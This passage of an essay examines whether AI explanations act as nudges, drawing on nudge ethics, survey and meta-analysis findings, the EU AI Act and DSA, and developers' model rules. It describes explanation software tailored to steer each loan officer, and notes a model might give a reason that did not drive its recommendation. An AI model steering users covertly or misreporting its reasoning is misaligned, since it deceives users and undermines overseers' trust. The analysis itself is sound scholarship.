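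More recently, Sunstein has put more emphasis on deceit. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview about his book *Manipulation* (2025), he calls manipulation "a form of trickery" that shows no respect for people's ability to think and choose for themselves. A highlight that always marks the largest score is hardly a trick. Software that marks a different score for each officer, chosen to sway that officer, looks much more like a trick if officers believe it follows a single rule. Invented scores are deceptive, and we can object to them without a theory of nudging.

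### The defence that every display steers

Defenders of nudging answer that no display of information is neutral. Lichtenberg makes the point with a case recounted by William Simon, a lawyer who defended a housekeeper he calls Mrs. Jones. The police had charged her with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident, and she had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon insisted that the decision was hers. He described the deal's advantages and then its disadvantages. After he ended by saying that the deal probably wouldn't have any bad practical consequences, "but it wouldn't be total justice", she was ready to refuse it.

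Simon then brought over a more experienced colleague, who mentioned the same considerations. But he put the disadvantages of a trial last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and left out the remark about justice. Mrs. Jones accepted the deal. Lichtenberg concludes that the distinction between informing people and nudging them almost never holds in practice, because anyone who gives information has to select and order it.

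The case applies closely to AI explanations. A designer who shows the inputs has to put them in some order, and one who shows only three has to leave out the rest. Showing no explanation also has an effect, because the officer may then focus on the largest number or the top line. A truthful highlight can do better by bringing a tired officer back to a figure they would have wanted to consider, as Chetty and colleagues' price tags reminded shoppers of a tax they already knew about.

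Hausman grants that some influence is unavoidable but denies that this excuses "calculated nudging". A cafeteria director must put the dishes somewhere, but she doesn't have to study which position will sell the most cake. Lichtenberg questions whether non-coercive influence imposes one person's will on another, and sees little merit in leaving to chance what a well-meaning person could arrange better.

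Software gives designers an option that Simon didn't have. A lawyer talking to a client can't help reacting to her, but a program can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as listing all inputs by the size of their scores, with plus and minus signs, for every officer and applicant. The order will still influence people, but nobody will have chosen it to get a particular answer in a particular case, and an auditor can check that the program follows the rule. The argument that every display steers people therefore justifies some emphasis, but it gives much less support to a system that predicts each user's response and chooses the emphasis accordingly.

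### What people accept

Sunstein (2015), in *Do People Like Nudges?*, draws on a nationally representative survey and other evidence to conclude that people widely support the kinds of nudges that democratic societies have adopted. He adds that such evidence can't resolve the ethical questions. Approval of a government's health campaign is also weak evidence that people would accept a bank adjusting the reasons its software gives.

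Yang, Kagawa and Baba showed participants explanations that partly described the participants' own criteria instead of the AI system's. At the end of the experiment, they revealed this and asked whether such adjustments were acceptable and whether users should be told.

In the task about reoffending, 71.8 percent disagreed with the adjustment, 95.2 percent called disclosure necessary, and 64.7 percent thought it should be mandatory. People were more willing to accept the adjustment for subjective or low-stakes decisions, such as predicting whether someone would want another date, but still expected disclosure.

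The participants judged explanations that were inaccurate about the system, so their answers don't show what people think of truthful but selective emphasis. They had also just learned that the researchers had misled them, which may have made them stricter than people who read about the practice in the abstract. But they had experienced the practice themselves, which people answering a general question about nudges may not have.

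### Whether disclosure weakens the influence

Disclosing a nudge does not seem to weaken it. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. Nudges that came with a message about the nudge changed behaviour more than covert ones, by a medium-sized amount, which does not support the philosopher Luc Bovens's 2009 suggestion that nudges "work best in the dark". The messages made no difference to how people perceived the nudge or its source.

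We can infer little about explanations from this result, because 88 percent of the effects came from research on defaults. A default still saves people effort after they learn about it. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The advantage of transparent nudges also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge. Researchers need such a group to measure how much a nudge changed behaviour.

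A notice can disclose that a nudge exists, what it is for, how it works or who is behind it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two kinds of notice for people about to talk to a persuasive chatbot. One group saw the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content and read that they would be talking to an AI system. Another group also learned that the chatbot would try to persuade them with facts, evidence and expert opinions, and a banner reminded them throughout that it was "instructed to change your opinion". A third group saw no notice. Participants who saw a notice had to spend at least ten seconds on that page. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion.

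Explanations are probably more like the chatbot than like defaults, because explanations and the chatbot both work largely through what people read and whether they trust it. Someone who learns that the software picked its reasons to get an approval has grounds to discount them. If disclosure weakens an explanation for that reason, the designer had no good claim to the influence lost. But people may also discount sound arguments after a warning. A study would need to check whether disclosure makes users reject mainly bad recommendations or good and bad ones alike.

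### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most direct legal rule on steering. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the system causes people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

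The harm may fall on someone other than the user, so the ban could cover explanations designed to make judges or loan officers discriminate. It almost certainly would not cover a highlight that sells slightly more coffee. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. But the guidelines aren't binding, and nobody has settled how much selective emphasis it takes to "appreciably" impair a decision when every statement on the screen is true.

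Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those that assess creditworthiness, so an applicant refused credit by a bank could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 depends on those rules because they determine which systems count as high-risk.

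The right to an explanation belongs to the applicant, so it doesn't protect a loan officer whom the display has steered. It also doesn't specify what makes an explanation meaningful, so the bank could cite income, debt or a counterfactual, and might pick the most convenient reason over the most important one.

The EU's highest court has been somewhat more specific about a similar right in data protection law. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, it held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested a counterfactual explanation might be enough.

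The Digital Services Act separately requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Very large platforms must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. These rules require a global explanation but not a reason for each recommended item, and they don't regulate whether a reason such as "because you liked" describes how the system works. Another article forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, except where consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. A streaming service that only shows its own licensed catalogue generally falls outside these rules, because they apply to services that publish content supplied by their users.

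### The developers' own rules

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant to steer users to pursue an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which is also how an explanation can act as a nudge. But a bank that uses the model also has an agenda, and the rule doesn't determine how far the bank may instruct the model to stress the reasons for approval.

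Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants its model Claude to have. It asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, which applies the publicity principle to a single conversation. Businesses that build products with Claude may restrict and adjust what it does, but may not direct it to manipulate users against their own interests. In the loan example, that rule covers the bank's loan officers, who are users, but not the applicants they assess, so the hardest question remains a matter of judgment.

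Both documents describe what a model should try to do, which training may not fully achieve. They address deliberate steering better than honest error. Under the constitution, the reasoning Claude writes before an answer should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. A model with poor access to its own workings could try to comply and still give the loan officer a reason that did not affect the recommendation.
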